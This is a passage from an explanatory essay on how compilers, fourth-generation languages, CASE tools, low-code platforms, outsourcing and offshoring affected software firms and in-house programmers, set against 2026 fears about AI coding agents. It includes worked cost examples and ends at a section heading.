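# Cheap code before AI: how outsourcing, offshoring and code generators affected software firms and in-house engineers

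## Where companies get their software and how they choose

Business software is the code that companies use to pay their staff, keep their accounts, take orders and run their equipment. Some companies write it themselves, and many buy it from firms that specialize in it. These software firms exist in large part because programmers are scarce and expensive. If code becomes very cheap, will customers still need software firms?

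By early 2026, AI coding agents (systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision) had become good enough to worry investors. Kahn reported in *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS* (2026), a Fortune article, that many investors thought a business could have an agent write the software it needed and stop paying vendors such as Salesforce and ServiceNow. Software shares fell steeply that February. SaaS, or software as a service, is software that the vendor runs and customers rent by subscription. Code had become cheap several times before, first through tools that generated it and later through contractors and programmers in low-wage countries, and there is a long record of who lost work and who kept it in those episodes.

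### Three sources of software

A company can get software from an in-house team of engineers it employs to write programs for its own use. It can hire a services firm such as Accenture or Infosys, which sells programming and systems work by contract. Or it can buy from a product firm such as SAP or Salesforce, which writes a program once and sells it to many customers. The statisticians who compile the US national accounts call these three kinds of software own-account, custom and prepackaged.

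Spending on in-house software is easy to overlook because there are no invoices for it. In *Computer Software*, written for a 1994 workshop at the US National Academy of Sciences, Glynn estimated internal development at as much as $150 billion to $200 billion a year, compared with about $92 billion for programming services, systems integration and packaged software combined. Most of the internal spending went to maintaining and improving existing programs.

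In the mid-1950s hardly anyone sold programs as a separate product. According to Campbell-Kelly's *Development and Structure of the International Software Industry, 1950-1990* (1995), companies got some programs from the manufacturer with the machine, swapped others for free through user groups such as SHARE, and hired their own programmers to write the rest. A mainframe cost about $100,000 a year, so the programmers' wages were a tolerable added expense.

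Contractors did programming that companies' own staff did not cover. Two former IBM programmers founded the Computer Usage Company in New York in March 1955 with $40,000, and their first staff worked from a founder's apartment. The System Development Corporation was far larger and put 700 programmers on the US air defence system SAGE, at a time when the whole country had an estimated 1,200. By the end of the 1960s some 2,800 firms sold contract programming, but by the figures in Steinmueller's *The U.S. Software Industry* (1995), users were buying less than a tenth of their software from outside.

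Software products came last, and they emerged because code was expensive to write. Over the 1960s, computers became roughly a hundred times more powerful, while programmers became at most two or three times as productive. The new machines could run very large programs, but few companies could recover the cost of writing one for themselves. A contractor could recover it by selling the same program to ten or a hundred customers. IBM sped up the shift to products in 1969, when it began to price software separately from its computers. The Computer History Museum, in *Software Becomes a Product*, attributes the decision to an antitrust suit, but Campbell-Kelly considers the motive unsettled.

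Mark IV, a program for managing files, shows how much less it could cost to buy software than to write it. Its maker, Informatics, estimated the development cost at $500,000 and in 1967 set the price at $30,000, so seventeen sales would cover development. A customer that wanted to write the same program itself would have had to pay the full $500,000. By 1973 Mark IV had 600 installations.

Suppose cheap code had cut the development cost to $50,000 and Informatics had kept its price. The saving from buying would have shrunk from $470,000 to $20,000, and a customer with a special requirement might well have built its own software. The investors' argument of 2026 uses the same reasoning. It omits the vendor's ability to cut its price, since its own costs have fallen too, and everything a customer pays for besides the writing of code.

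### Outsourcing and offshoring

People often confuse outsourcing and offshoring, two of the ways companies have sought cheaper code. Outsourcing is paying another company, in any country, to do work that a company's own staff did or could do. Offshoring is moving work to another country, whether to a contractor or to the company's own staff there. The economists Blinder and Krueger (2009) made the same distinction in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, and two of their examples fill the right-hand column below. They counted programmers among the workers whose jobs could most easily move abroad, though neither example involves programming.

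| | Work stays in the home country | Work moves abroad |
|---|---|---|
| **Own staff do it** | Neither: Boeing wrote software for its own use | Offshoring only: JP Morgan Chase analysed securities at its offices in India |
| **Another company does it** | Outsourcing only: IBM developed the SABRE reservation system for American Airlines | Both: IBM moved a call centre to India and hired Wipro to run it |

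A company's own office in a lower-wage country is called a captive centre or, now more usually in India, a global capability centre. JP Morgan Chase used one to get work done at Indian wages under its own managers. American Airlines instead paid American wages and relied on another company's engineers for a system of about a million lines of code.

### What it costs to use a market

The theory of why companies make some things and buy others starts with *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937). Coase asked why companies exist when people could, in principle, buy every task from one another on the market. He answered that there is "a cost of using the price mechanism". A buyer has to find out the prices, then negotiate and conclude a contract for each exchange.

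The longer a contract lasts, the less a buyer can foresee what it will want the supplier to do, so a long contract states only the limits and leaves the details for later. Employment is a contract of this kind, in which an employee agrees to follow directions within limits. But directing people also has costs, which rise as a company takes on more work because its managers organise it less well and make more mistakes. Coase concluded that a company will grow until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm.

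For software, this comes down to a comparison of two sums. Building is the cheaper choice when

*cost of writing the code + cost of running the team < vendor's price + cost of dealing with the vendor*

Cheap code lowers the first term. It can also lower the vendor's price, and perhaps the cost of dealing with a contractor, who can show the customer a working version sooner. Coase wrote in a footnote that most inventions change both the cost of organising and the cost of using the market, and that a telephone could make firms larger or smaller depending on which cost it reduced more. We therefore can't answer the investors' question directly from his theory, but we can use it to identify which costs to look for.

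### The supplier's hold over its customer

Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics, studied what happens after parties sign a contract. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), he imagined a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a contract for many years of coal. The contract covers quantity, quality and price, but nobody can list every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to produce but more expensive to burn, and the contract may allow the mine to supply it. The plant can ask for cleaner coal, but the mine can demand a high price for agreeing because bringing coal from another mine would cost a great deal.

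Economists call this hold-up. A plant owner who expects it may build at a less convenient spot between several mines, or may buy the mine beforehand. Buying works because an owner has what Hart calls residual control rights, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. More generally, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences wrote in *Contract Theory* (2016) that a contract that cannot specify what the parties should do must specify who decides when they disagree. The party with the right to decide will have more bargaining power later, and so has more reason to invest now.

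A software vendor can be in the same position as the mine. A customer moves its records into the vendor's system, trains its staff on it and connects its other programs to it. Years later, the customer needs a change the contract doesn't cover. The vendor controls the code, so it decides whether to make the change and what to charge. Leaving would mean moving the data and retraining everybody, so the customer is likely to pay. Writing the software in-house is equivalent to buying the mine.

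Ownership also has drawbacks. A mine manager who becomes the plant's employee needs permission to try a better way of running the mine and may see little of the gain, so she has less reason to look for one. By the same logic, a vendor that can sell an improvement to thousands of customers has more reason to make it than an in-house team does. Hart also points out that buying the mine is not worth much if its manager is indispensable, because she can then demand more from her new employer. Similarly, a company that moves its billing program in-house no longer depends on a vendor, but if only one engineer understands the program, the company depends on that engineer instead.

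Some evidence suggests that software contracts are incomplete in practice. *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting* (Banerjee and Duflo, 2000) covers 230 custom projects by 125 Indian firms. Both the original contracts and the results of later renegotiation varied with the supplier's characteristics, which fits a model in which reputation matters. If the contracts had covered everything, the parties would have had little to renegotiate.

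Hart told Kahn he didn't think it was completely obvious whether AI would lead companies to buy more of their software or build more of it. Vendors can use AI to tailor their products more cheaply to each customer, which favours buying. But customers who resent lock-in, or the fees for taking their data elsewhere, may decide to build, and some may start building mainly to pressure vendors into offering better terms.

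### Payroll and trading systems

Payroll is the standard example of software to buy rather than build. Employers have similar payroll needs, most of the rules come from tax law, and a customer can check whether the pay is right. According to the industry blog Software Memories (2013), companies such as Automatic Data Processing (ADP) were selling payroll processing before IBM brought out its System/360 computers in the mid-1960s, and they charged by units of work such as the number of cheques. A contract for work priced this way leaves little unspecified. By Steinmueller's figures, ADP's revenue rose from $4.7 million in 1964 to $20 million in 1968.

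Payroll is also dangerous to replace. James Cortada, a historian of information technology who spent years at IBM, told Kahn that using AI to code such a system is like changing tyres on a car at 60 miles an hour. Cheaper code does little to answer that objection, because the savings would not make up for failing to pay staff on time.

A hedge fund's trading algorithm, which the online teaching text *Make vs. Buy Decision Frameworks* lists as an example of software to build, differs in nearly every respect. The fund changes it as markets change, so no specification stays complete for long. Its value also depends on competitors not having it, and an outside vendor would have a strong incentive to sell something similar to other funds. The first test in *Buy vs. build*, an Oil & Gas Journal discussion of systems for energy trading and risk management, is whether the system sets the company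 apart from its competitors. But an energy company that manages its contracts much as its rivals do has little to protect, so it can buy its trading software. Contract programming suits the cases in between, where a program is specific to one customer who can say fairly clearly what it should do.

Executives seem to think along mostly similar lines. Hung and Low (2008), in *Factors affecting the buy vs build decision in large Australian organisations*, interviewed senior IT managers at ten organisations with a turnover above $750 million. Strategy, competitive advantage, maturity, cost and fit with requirements weighed most in their decisions. Risk and ongoing support, which would include dependence on a vendor, were secondary. The sample is small, but these managers apparently worried less about hold-up than Hart's theory predicts.

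### Episodes of cheap code

Code, or the labour needed to write it, became much cheaper in each of these periods:

- **1957 to 1962:** programming languages closer to algebra and English, which a compiler turns into machine instructions. IBM introduced FORTRAN in 1957 and RPG in 1960, and offered COBOL in 1962.
- **1980s and early 1990s:** fourth-generation languages and CASE (computer-aided software engineering) tools, which generated programs from short descriptions or diagrams.
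- **From about 1989:** large contracts under which companies handed whole computing departments to services firms.
- **1990s and 2000s:** programmers in low-wage countries, above all India, working for contractors or in captive centres.
- **2010s:** low-code tools, with which staff assemble applications from ready-made parts.
- **From 2021:** AI assistants that complete a programmer's code, and after them coding agents.

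Contract programming is older than all of these, but clients in 1955 hired contractors for a scarce skill rather than a low price.

### How to recognise displacement

Displacement means a team or type of firm loses its work to a cheaper source. Cheap code can displace one group without displacing another, so each group requires separate evidence.

For an in-house team, the test is headcount. It is met when the company cuts or closes the team while the same work continues at a contractor, in a captive centre or through a product. Cuts at an employer that is simply shrinking do not count. The test is still met if the engineers find new jobs, including when some move to the contractor's payroll and keep doing the same work.

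A services firm is displaced when it loses revenue or market share to suppliers that do comparable work for less, or when it sells itself or closes for that reason. Market share can be a better measure than revenue, because a firm in a growing market may expand while cheaper rivals take most of the new business. Firms also fail for other reasons. The Computer Usage Company went bankrupt in 1986 after largely giving up contract programming to sell hardware and software together, and Campbell-Kelly attributes the bankruptcy to the company's failure to learn the hardware business.

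The test for product firms is stricter. A firm counts as displaced only if its customers stop paying for a product because they have written a replacement or hired somebody to write one. Customers who switch to a newer vendor's cheaper product are still buying from a software company, though the old vendor has lost, perhaps badly. A fall in share prices like that of February 2026 is not evidence of displacement for any of the three groups, because it reflects what investors expect customers to do.

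## Code generators before AI

A code generator turns a short or high-level description into working code. The table shows what users had to provide for each kind of tool, from compilers to low-code platforms, and what work the tool did not do.

| Tool | What the user supplied | What came out | What people still did by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers (FORTRAN, COBOL) | Step-by-step instructions in a notation close to algebra or English | Machine instructions | Working out every step, designing files, testing |
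| Report generators and fourth-generation languages (RPG, FOCUS) | The file, the fields, the totals and the sort order | A report, a query result or a data-entry screen | Describing the data, writing complicated logic |
| CASE tools (IEF, IEW) | Diagrams of the company's data and procedures | Design documents and, from some tools, code | Agreeing on requirements, linking new programs to old ones |
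| Visual programming (Visual Basic) | Windows and buttons drawn on the screen | The code that displays them | Writing what happens when somebody presses a button |
| Low-code platforms | Forms, tables and approval steps assembled from ready-made parts | An application running on the vendor's platform | Unusual rules, links to other systems, security, upkeep |

### Compilers and COBOL

Before compilers, programmers wrote a separate instruction for every small operation of the machine, such as fetching a number from memory or adding it to another. A COBOL programmer could write `ADD TAX TO PRICE`, and the compiler would generate those instructions. According to the consultant Roger Clarke, commentators thought that programmers wrote about as many lines a day as before, so their output rose roughly in proportion to the number of machine instructions each line replaced. The work also took less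 skill. The computer scientist Frederick Brooks wrote in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity.

The number of programmers grew, although a fivefold gain would have left four out of five without work if companies had wanted only a fixed amount of software. The United States had an estimated 1,200 programmers in the early days of SAGE. By 1991 a single Belgian bank, Generale Bank, had about 500 development staff, according to *The Benefits of CASE* (Jones, 1991). Much of the growth came from computers becoming far cheaper, but compilers clearly hadn't prevented it.

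### Fourth-generation languages and a sales report

A COBOL programmer had to spell out the steps for getting a result. With a report generator such as RPG, or one of the fourth-generation languages that followed, the user described the result and the tool worked out the steps. EDP Analyzer (1975), a newsletter for computing managers, expressed hope that such languages would be quicker to learn than COBOL and that good programmers in them would be easier to find. Vendors called these languages "nonprocedural". *A Productivity Analysis of Nonprocedural Languages* (Corcoran and Macmillan, 1982), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, described this as a marketing term, since many of the languages also contained step-by-step code.

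Suppose a manager wants total sales for each region, with a grand total at the bottom. In FOCUS, a fourth-generation language, the request takes four lines:

```
TABLE FILE SALES
SUM AMOUNT COLUMN-TOTAL
BY REGION
END
```

It follows the pattern of an example in Information Builders' *FOCUS Language*, which adds up salaries by department. For the same report in COBOL, the vendor lists ten steps that the programmer has to write out, from opening the data and sorting it to printing the totals and closing the files. A plain COBOL version of the sales report comes to nearly 60 lines. About 30 of them name the files and describe the records, and the rest do the work. This part adds up the sales and checks whether a new region has begun:

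```
ADD-SALE.
    IF S-REGION NOT = THIS-REGION
        PERFORM WRITE-REGION.
    ADD S-AMOUNT TO REGION-TOTAL GRAND-TOTAL.
    PERFORM READ-SALE.
WRITE-REGION.
    MOVE THIS-REGION TO R-REGION.
    MOVE REGION-TOTAL TO R-AMOUNT.
    WRITE REPORT-LINE.
    MOVE S-REGION TO THIS-REGION.
    MOVE 0 TO REGION-TOTAL.
```

Comparing sixty lines of COBOL with four of FOCUS slightly overstates FOCUS's advantage. Someone also has to describe the sales file to FOCUS, though only once for all reports, and COBOL programmers could store their record descriptions and copy them into each program. A fairer count is about 27 lines against four. The difference matters more when the manager asks for a change to the report. To break each region down by salesperson, a FOCUS user adds the line `BY SALESPERSON`, while a COBOL programmer adds another sort key, another stored name and another check.

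Whether a programmer uses COBOL or FOCUS, somebody still has to decide what counts as a sale, including whether to subtract returned goods and which region gets the credit for a customer with offices in two. If the sales file has no record of returns, a four-line FOCUS program will produce the same wrong total as a 60-line COBOL program, although it will take less time to write.

### The forecast of programming without programmers

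Around 1980, companies wanted far more programs than their staff could write. Corcoran and Macmillan described a user whose report would have to wait two years, and they cited an estimate that the need for programmers would soon equal the population of California. James Martin's *Application development without programmers* (1982) was the best-known answer to the shortage. In the preface, which is less drastic than the title, Martin wrote that development had changed little in 20 years and that the new languages promised to change its "entire fabric". He expected major changes in the jobs of everyone from the manager to the junior programmer, and he expected programmers to resist some of them.

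Martin also had a business interest in the forecast. In 1979 he founded the company that became KnowledgeWare, a leading vendor of CASE tools, according to the company history on LittleSis, a database of business connections. A firm named after him, James Martin Associates, sold a competing tool, IEF.

He was right that people outside the computing department would take over some of the work. EDP Analyzer's *'Programming' by End Users* (1981) had already found companies, large and small, whose employees handled their own queries and reports and built some complete applications.

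But companies still needed programmers. Ten years after Martin's book, Kemerer's *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* (1992) described demand for software as high and growing, and qualified developers as scarce. Programmers also still used the older languages. Woodward's *Trends in Systems Development Among PEP Members* (1989) analysed 344 projects from the second half of the 1980s, most of them British. Third-generation languages such as COBOL made up 80% of the code and fourth-generation languages 10%, and use of the newer languages had not grown significantly over the period.

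Employers would hardly have been short of programmers in 1992 if the tools had made most of them redundant, although a shortage doesn't show how many programmers were employed. The number of programmers after 2000 is a poorer test of Martin's forecast because offshoring affected it too.

### What the tools did for productivity

Some of the largest claims rested on poor comparisons. At the tractor maker Deere & Co., programmers using IBM's Application Development Facility appeared to need a twelfth of the time COBOL would have taken. Corcoran and Macmillan pointed out that the COBOL time was an estimate. It also covered two functions, looking up and updating records, which the IBM tool handled in a single program.

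Misra and Jalics (1988), in *Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development*, compared one application written in COBOL and in two fourth-generation tools, dBase III and PC/Focus. Both tools needed less code than COBOL, but only dBase III reduced development time, and the PC/Focus version took longer to develop than the COBOL one. The COBOL version ran fastest. Mresse (1988), in *Comments, with reply, on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'*, objected to the experimental set-up and to any conclusion that the new languages had no advantage. Misra and Jalics replied that they had never suggested the languages were unnecessary.

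A single application is limited evidence either way. Woodward and Jones had far more data because they worked for Butler Cox, a London consultancy whose clients submitted details of their projects. They measured output in function points, which count what a program does for its users, such as the reports it prints and the files it keeps, rather than its lines of code. Woodward found that fourth-generation languages made up 10% of the code but supplied as much as 30% of the function. Medium-sized projects that relied heavily on these languages delivered function about three times as fast as those that used them little. But the companies also had to maintain their old COBOL programs, which offset the gains on new ones.

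Two years later Jones compared projects that used various CASE tools with 507 that used none:

| Tools used | Projects | Function points per person-month, compared with no CASE |
|---|---|---|
| Any CASE tool | 320 | Nearly 10% fewer |
| Analyst workbenches (tools for diagrams and design) alone | 8 | About 25% fewer |
| Code generators | 30 | About 55% more |

Jones also compared the eight projects that used only analyst workbenches with 28 that combined them with a fourth-generation language, and concluded that these languages typically raised productivity by up to 60%. The tools that wrote code helped, but the drawing and design tools seem to have added work, since effort in the design stage rose by nearly 25% across all the CASE projects. The code-generator projects also had about 35% fewer errors per function point, though only 14 of them reported errors. Companies chose which projects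 to use the tools on, so part of the difference may come from the projects themselves. The CASE projects as a whole were larger than the others and under more time pressure, which would make the tools look worse than they were.

Some users did much better than the averages. A regional Crédit Agricole bank in France cut its maintenance work from 500 hours a month to 100 over three years. It credited a CASE tool called PACBASE and its own quality control for making its systems more reliable.

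### Shelved tools and failed vendors

CASE tools sold well despite these results. Worldwide sales reached an estimated $750 million in 1990, nearly four times the 1987 figure. But buyers used the tools for only a minority of their development work. Of the Butler Cox clients who answered a survey, 88% used CASE, for 27% of their development work. In an American survey of 300 organisations, 80% used it, for 10% of the work.

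Kemerer cited someone else's study, which found that 70% of CASE tools and techniques were never used a year after their introduction. Another 25% were used by only one group, and the remaining 5% were widely used but not to capacity. He thought the learning curve explained part of this. Developers are slower on their first projects with a new tool than they were without it, and a manager who expected an immediate gain may give up before the tool helps.

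Kemerer quoted one forecast that buyers' productivity would fall by half for six months, return to its old level for the next six, and then run 30% to 50% above it. At those rates, a team would lose three months' worth of output in the first six months. After the first year, it would need another six months to make up the loss at the higher rate, or ten at the lower. The tool would therefore break even after roughly 18 to 22 months, not counting its price, and a manager who reviewed it after a year would see only a loss. Kemerer warned that the industry's forecasts contradicted one another and that nobody had published data on the size of the effect.

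Jones reported that the tools cost a typical American department with 200 developers nearly $6.5 million over five years, including training and workstations. One organisation spent about £300,000 on IEF over a year and a half and then stopped generating applications with it. The organisation's technical manager had no complaint about the tool itself but said the department had underestimated the costs, the training and the need for consultants.

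IBM tried to make the tools work together. Its plan, AD/Cycle, was to store a company's designs in a central repository on a mainframe, where tools from several vendors could share them. The partners were Bachman, Index Technology and KnowledgeWare, and in 1989 IBM bought 8.7% of KnowledgeWare. When IBM launched the plan, Tech Monitor reported that none of the new products would be available before the following June. George Schussel (1990) warned in the magazine Datamation that much of the technology was untested and that AD/Cycle might "collapse under its own weight".

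It did collapse, though perhaps for a different reason. Companies were moving from mainframes to client/server systems, in which desktop computers share the work with servers on a network. According to Tech Monitor, IBM said that customers wanted to develop software in small groups on many kinds of hardware, without tying everything to the mainframe. A later account on Schussel's website also attributes the collapse to client/server systems, which were more practical and cheaper. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the manager in charge of the repository's technical development had left for a competitor.

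The tool vendors suffered as well. Jones saw many of them merging or selling themselves by 1991, and in 1994 Sterling Software absorbed KnowledgeWare, which had annual sales of $132.5 million. A change in computing seems to have hurt these firms more than any cheaper source of the same tools did. At least one customer, the investment bank First Boston, did have its own CASE tool. Banker and Kauffman studied it over several years in *Measuring the Development Performance of Integrated Computer Aided Software Engineering (I-CASE)* (1992).

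### Brooks's argument about accidental difficulty

In 1986, Brooks predicted that no single tool or technique would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. He argued that the hard thing about software is "deciding what to say, not saying it". Deciding what to say, which he called the essential part, means specifying, designing and testing what the program should do, including all the exceptions and the arbitrary rules of the organisations it has to fit. Saying it, which he called the accidental part, means expressing the design in a form that a computer can run.

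The argument depends on a piece of arithmetic. If a tool speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor of *k*, the effort that remains is

*(1 − s) + s/k*

If writing code takes 30% of the effort on a project and a tool makes it ten times faster, the project still needs 73% of the original effort, so productivity rises by only 37%. If the tool made coding instantaneous, the gain would be 43%. A tenfold gain requires removing at least nine-tenths of all the effort, and Brooks doubted that so much of it was still accidental. Compilers had already removed the largest part of the accidental effort, so he expected later languages to bring smaller gains.

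Jones's results fit this fairly well. A 55% gain in productivity means the same function took about 65% of the effort, so the code generators saved roughly a third. *Software Productivity* (1986), a report by the market research firm INPUT, made a similar point about earlier tools. It expressed serious doubt that they had improved performance and gave as one reason that they were aimed at code and databases rather than at whole systems.

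Yorkshire Water, a British utility, believed that a CASE tool and an application generator had made it six times as productive. If so, by the formula, the tools removed at least five-sixths of the work. But the figure seems to come from delivering three times the functionality in half the planned time, and a comparison with a plan is weaker evidence than a comparison with a finished project.

Brooks himself wrote that generators worked very well for sorting programs and for some systems that solve differential equations. Both kinds of problem can be described with a few parameters, and both have well-known methods of solution and clear rules for choosing among them. Sales reports are much the same, which is probably why reports were among the first jobs to move from programmers to users.

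The spreadsheet is harder to reconcile with Brooks's argument. He noted that people routinely used spreadsheets and simple databases for many applications that programmers would once have written in COBOL or RPG. He classed deciding what to build as essential work, but much of that work was explaining the decision to a programmer, correcting misunderstandings and asking for changes. An accountant who built her own spreadsheet didn't have to explain it to anyone, so the tool removed part of what Brooks called essential, at least for programs small enough for one person to understand.

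He was harsher about visual programming. He believed nothing convincing would ever come of it, because a program has several overlapping structures and no single drawing can show them all. He observed that programmers drew their flow charts after writing the program. This seems right about a program's logic, but a person can draw a window or a form. Woodward found that fourth-generation languages did particularly well with screen painters, tools for laying out a screen by drawing it. Similarly, in Visual Basic, which Microsoft released in 1991, the programmer drew the window and then wrote ordinary code for each button.

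### Who lost work to the generators

Programmers lost particular tasks to compilers, which took over the translation into machine instructions, and to users, who handled many queries, reports and small calculations themselves with fourth-generation languages or spreadsheets. For an in-house team with a two-year backlog, this mostly meant starting the next job sooner. In Jones's survey, a smaller development staff was among the benefits that fell short of expectations. None of the studies describes a company that closed its programming department because it had bought a generator.

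It is also hard to find an application vendor that lost customers to generated code, even though generators made it cheaper for customers to build their own software. Brooks observed that packages for payroll, inventory and accounts, which users had rejected in the 1950s and 1960s, were in high demand in the 1980s. He attributed the change to the price of hardware. A company that bought a $2 million computer in 1960 could afford another $250,000 for a custom payroll program, but one that bought a $50,000 office machine could not, so it changed its payroll procedures to suit a package.

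Jones's 55% gain would have cut the cost of that custom program to about $161,000, still more than three times the price of the machine. A package vendor could spread its development costs over hundreds of buyers, so a saving of a third did little to help a customer who wanted to build a program of their own. Brooks also noted that a purchased program priced at $100,000 cost only about as much as employing one programmer for a year.

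EDP Analyzer's *Replacing Old Applications* (1983) recommended code generators, packaged software and fourth-generation languages to managers who wanted to get rid of old programs. CASE tools did little for the firms that sold packaged software. Dun & Bradstreet, then one of the world's largest software providers, spent a year evaluating more than 100 CASE products and found none robust enough to build its future packages.

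### Low-code up to 2026

Low-code platforms revived the idea of programming by people who weren't programmers, this time in a web browser. To build an application for holiday requests, an office manager draws a form with two date fields, chooses who has to approve it and picks a message to send afterwards. The platform creates the database table and web page and hosts them on the vendor's servers. A developer may still have to connect the application to payroll, add the rules for part-time staff and make sure that only the right people can see medical leave. No-code platforms are the same kind of product for users who write no code.

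These applications again leave customers dependent on a supplier. An application that exists only as settings on one vendor's platform usually won't run on another, so a customer who leaves has to rebuild it. Companies that chose fourth-generation languages took a similar risk. Woodward counted 44 such languages in his sample, and none was as dominant as COBOL.

By 2026 low-code was merging with AI. Creatio, a no-code vendor, added a tool for developing applications by conversation (Gillin, 2026, *Creatio expands beyond its no-code roots with conversational development tool*). In November, Dynamic Business' *The complete guide to low-code and no-code AI app builders in 2026* described founders with no coding experience who could type a description and have a web application with a database and user log-ins running in under an hour. The guide is promotional, but coding agents can produce such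 an application from a description. People who can get one that way have less reason to learn a low-code platform, so platform vendors may be more exposed to AI than sellers of accounting or payroll systems.

CNews' review of Russian low-code platforms, *Лоукод ускоряет разработку, но требует больше контроля* (2026), found that they now included AI tools but that customers still had to deal with architecture, security, maintenance and running costs. *Бизнес осваивает разработку без программирования* (2026), published in the Russian business daily Vedomosti on 1 December, reported that low-code and no-code platforms speed up the creation of business applications, but that companies using them still need IT specialists.

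## What outsourced and offshore code really cost

Offshoring reduced the price of each programming hour, and the price gap was much larger than any saving from code generators, which reduced the number of hours it took to write a program. *The Hidden Costs of Offshore Outsourcing* (Overby, 2003) reported that nobody was saving 80% by offshoring and that few companies could claim even half of that, although vendors claimed in 2003 that work costing $100 an hour in the United States would cost $20 in Bangalore or Beijing. United Technologies, which had a reputation for offshoring well, was saving just over 20%.

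### From the client's office to Bangalore

India's software industry started by sending programmers abroad. The first went to the United States in 1974 to work for the computer maker Burroughs, according to *Globalization and Offshoring of Software*, a report by Aspray, Mayadas and Vardi for the Association for Computing Machinery. They worked on the customer's premises because international data links were too poor for them to work from India.

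In the late 1990s the Indian firms began to take much of this work back to India. *Globally Distributed Software Development Project Performance* (Ramasubbu and Balan, 2007) describes how this worked at a services firm with more than 19,000 employees. When the firm won a contract, a manager assembled a team, mostly from the Indian office. Some members flew to the firm's American centre and typically stayed until the customer accepted the program, while the rest worked in India. Those in America could ask the customer what a requirement meant and pass the answer to their colleagues in India.

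Visiting programmers were expensive because customers had to pay them the going American rate. Hank Zupnick, the head of IT at GE Real Estate, told Overby that 80% or 85% of the staff had to be offshore "or the numbers just don't work". But the vendor had an incentive to bring programmers to America, because it earned a much higher margin on them there than in India, where it paid a programmer around $10 an hour and charged the customer about $20. Customers also often liked having the programmers close by, so the share of staff on site could easily creep up.

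### The year-2000 repairs

The first very large order was for year-2000 repairs. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of a year. In 1999, such a program could calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as 99 minus 65, or 34. In 2000, it would calculate 0 minus 65 and get an age of minus 65. Companies had to find and correct every such calculation before a deadline that nobody could postpone.

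Repairing date handling suited overseas contractors because the old program served as most of the specification. The repaired program had to do what it had always done, except with dates, and a customer could check it by running both versions on the same records. According to Aspray and colleagues, the surge in demand made big companies willing to try overseas vendors, and enough of the trials went well for Indian firms to win larger projects. The average project grew from 5 person-years in 1991 to 20 in 2003.

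Cheaper data links made a big difference to offshoring. In 1998 Textron Financial spent six months and $100,000 setting up a line to India for its year-2000 work, and then $10,000 a month to run it. The dot-com boom left many countries with plenty of cheap network capacity. Large companies had also settled on a few standard products, such as Oracle's databases and SAP's business software, so a vendor could train its staff on those and sell their skills to many customers.

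Certificates helped customers trust firms they had never dealt with. The Capability Maturity Model (CMM), from Carnegie Mellon University, rates on a scale of one to five how consistently an organisation follows defined procedures when it develops software. Most of the Indian vendors were at level 3 or 5. Their customers were often at lower levels, and DHL's American IT department took a year to reach level 2. A vendor that works from written procedures needs written requirements, and some customers were used to agreeing on requirements in informal conversation.

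Under a fixed-price contract, the customer knew the vendor's bill in advance and the vendor paid for its own overruns. These contracts were common by the 2000s. *Configuring global software teams* (Ramasubbu, Cataldo and colleagues, 2011) covers 362 distributed projects at four companies, and 306 of them had fixed prices. But a fixed price doesn't cover the hours worked by the customer's own staff.

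By the mid-2000s India's software and service exporters were growing at 20% to 25% a year, but they were still small by world standards. India had 16.4% of the market for application development, but that market was only about 5% of all software services, so India's share of the whole was less than 1%. Estimates of the world's annual offshoring trade ranged from $1.3 billion to $32 billion, depending on which products and companies the estimators counted.

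### The effective cost of an hour

Effective cost is the full cost of code that a customer has accepted and put to use. To compare offshore work with one hour of in-house work, we can calculate it as

*average hourly rate × hours needed to match one in-house hour + specification, management, review and rework*

In an illustrative case, an in-house programmer costs $100 an hour. The vendor charges $30 an hour for the 80% of hours worked in India and $90 for the 20% worked on site, an average of $24 + $18 = $42. The distributed team needs 30% more hours to write the same program, so the work an in-house programmer does in an hour costs $54.60. The customer's own managers, testers and specification writers add $15, for a total of $69.60. The customer therefore saves about 30%, even though the hourly rate in India is 70% below the in-house cost.

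The saving depends heavily on how the hours are split between the two sites. If half of the hours were on site, the average rate would be $60, the total would be $93, and the saving would shrink to 7%. With the original split, the offshore team could take twice as long as the in-house team before the customer lost money. This helps explain why companies kept offshoring work despite so many complaints about productivity.

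Parkinson (2006), in *What's The Real Cost of Your Offshore Operations?*, made a similar calculation with data from his own projects. He assumed that 30% of the team worked on site at $85 an hour and 70% in India at $12, and he added $20 an hour for infrastructure and extra procedures. His dispersed teams had been 38% less productive on average, but after about four years of practice the loss was 22%. The table shows the formula with his figures.

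| Per hour of in-house work | Illustrative example | Parkinson, 38% loss | Parkinson, 22% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house cost | $100 | $85 | $85 |
| Average offshore rate | $42 | $33.90 | $33.90 |
| Extra hours needed | 30% | 61% | 28% |
| Cost of those hours | $54.60 | $54.68 | $43.46 |
| Overheads | $15 | $32.26 | $25.64 |
| Effective cost | $69.60 | $86.94 | $69.10 |
| Saving | 30% | −2% | 19% |

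His result depends on the $12 rate, his price for newer locations in India and elsewhere in Asia. For "mature" India he gave $45. At that rate, even the experienced teams would cost about $99 to replace an hour of in-house work, and keeping the work in-house would have been cheaper.

Overby estimated the extras separately, as percentages on top of the contract:

- choosing a vendor: 1% to 10%
- handing over the work: 2% to 3%
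- layoffs: 3% to 5%
- lost productivity: 3% to 27%
- better procedures: 1% to 10%
- managing the contract: 6% to 10%

The extra costs add up to between 16% and 65%. Even 65% would only raise a $20 hour to $33, which is still 67% less than $100, so the extras can't explain why United Technologies saved only 20%. On-site staff at American rates probably account for much of the difference, and an in-house hour may really have cost less than $100.

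Some of these percentages also look low compared with what the managers she interviewed had experienced. At Barry-Wehmiller, a packaging manufacturer, staff spent 100 hours writing the specification for a 1,000-hour project. During a handover, a company paid for both the visiting programmer and the employee who trained them, and neither produced any code. Radio Shack sent work to India at 4 p.m. and got it back at 10 the next morning. Its testers couldn't keep up, so it had to hire temporary ones.

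### Savings in field studies

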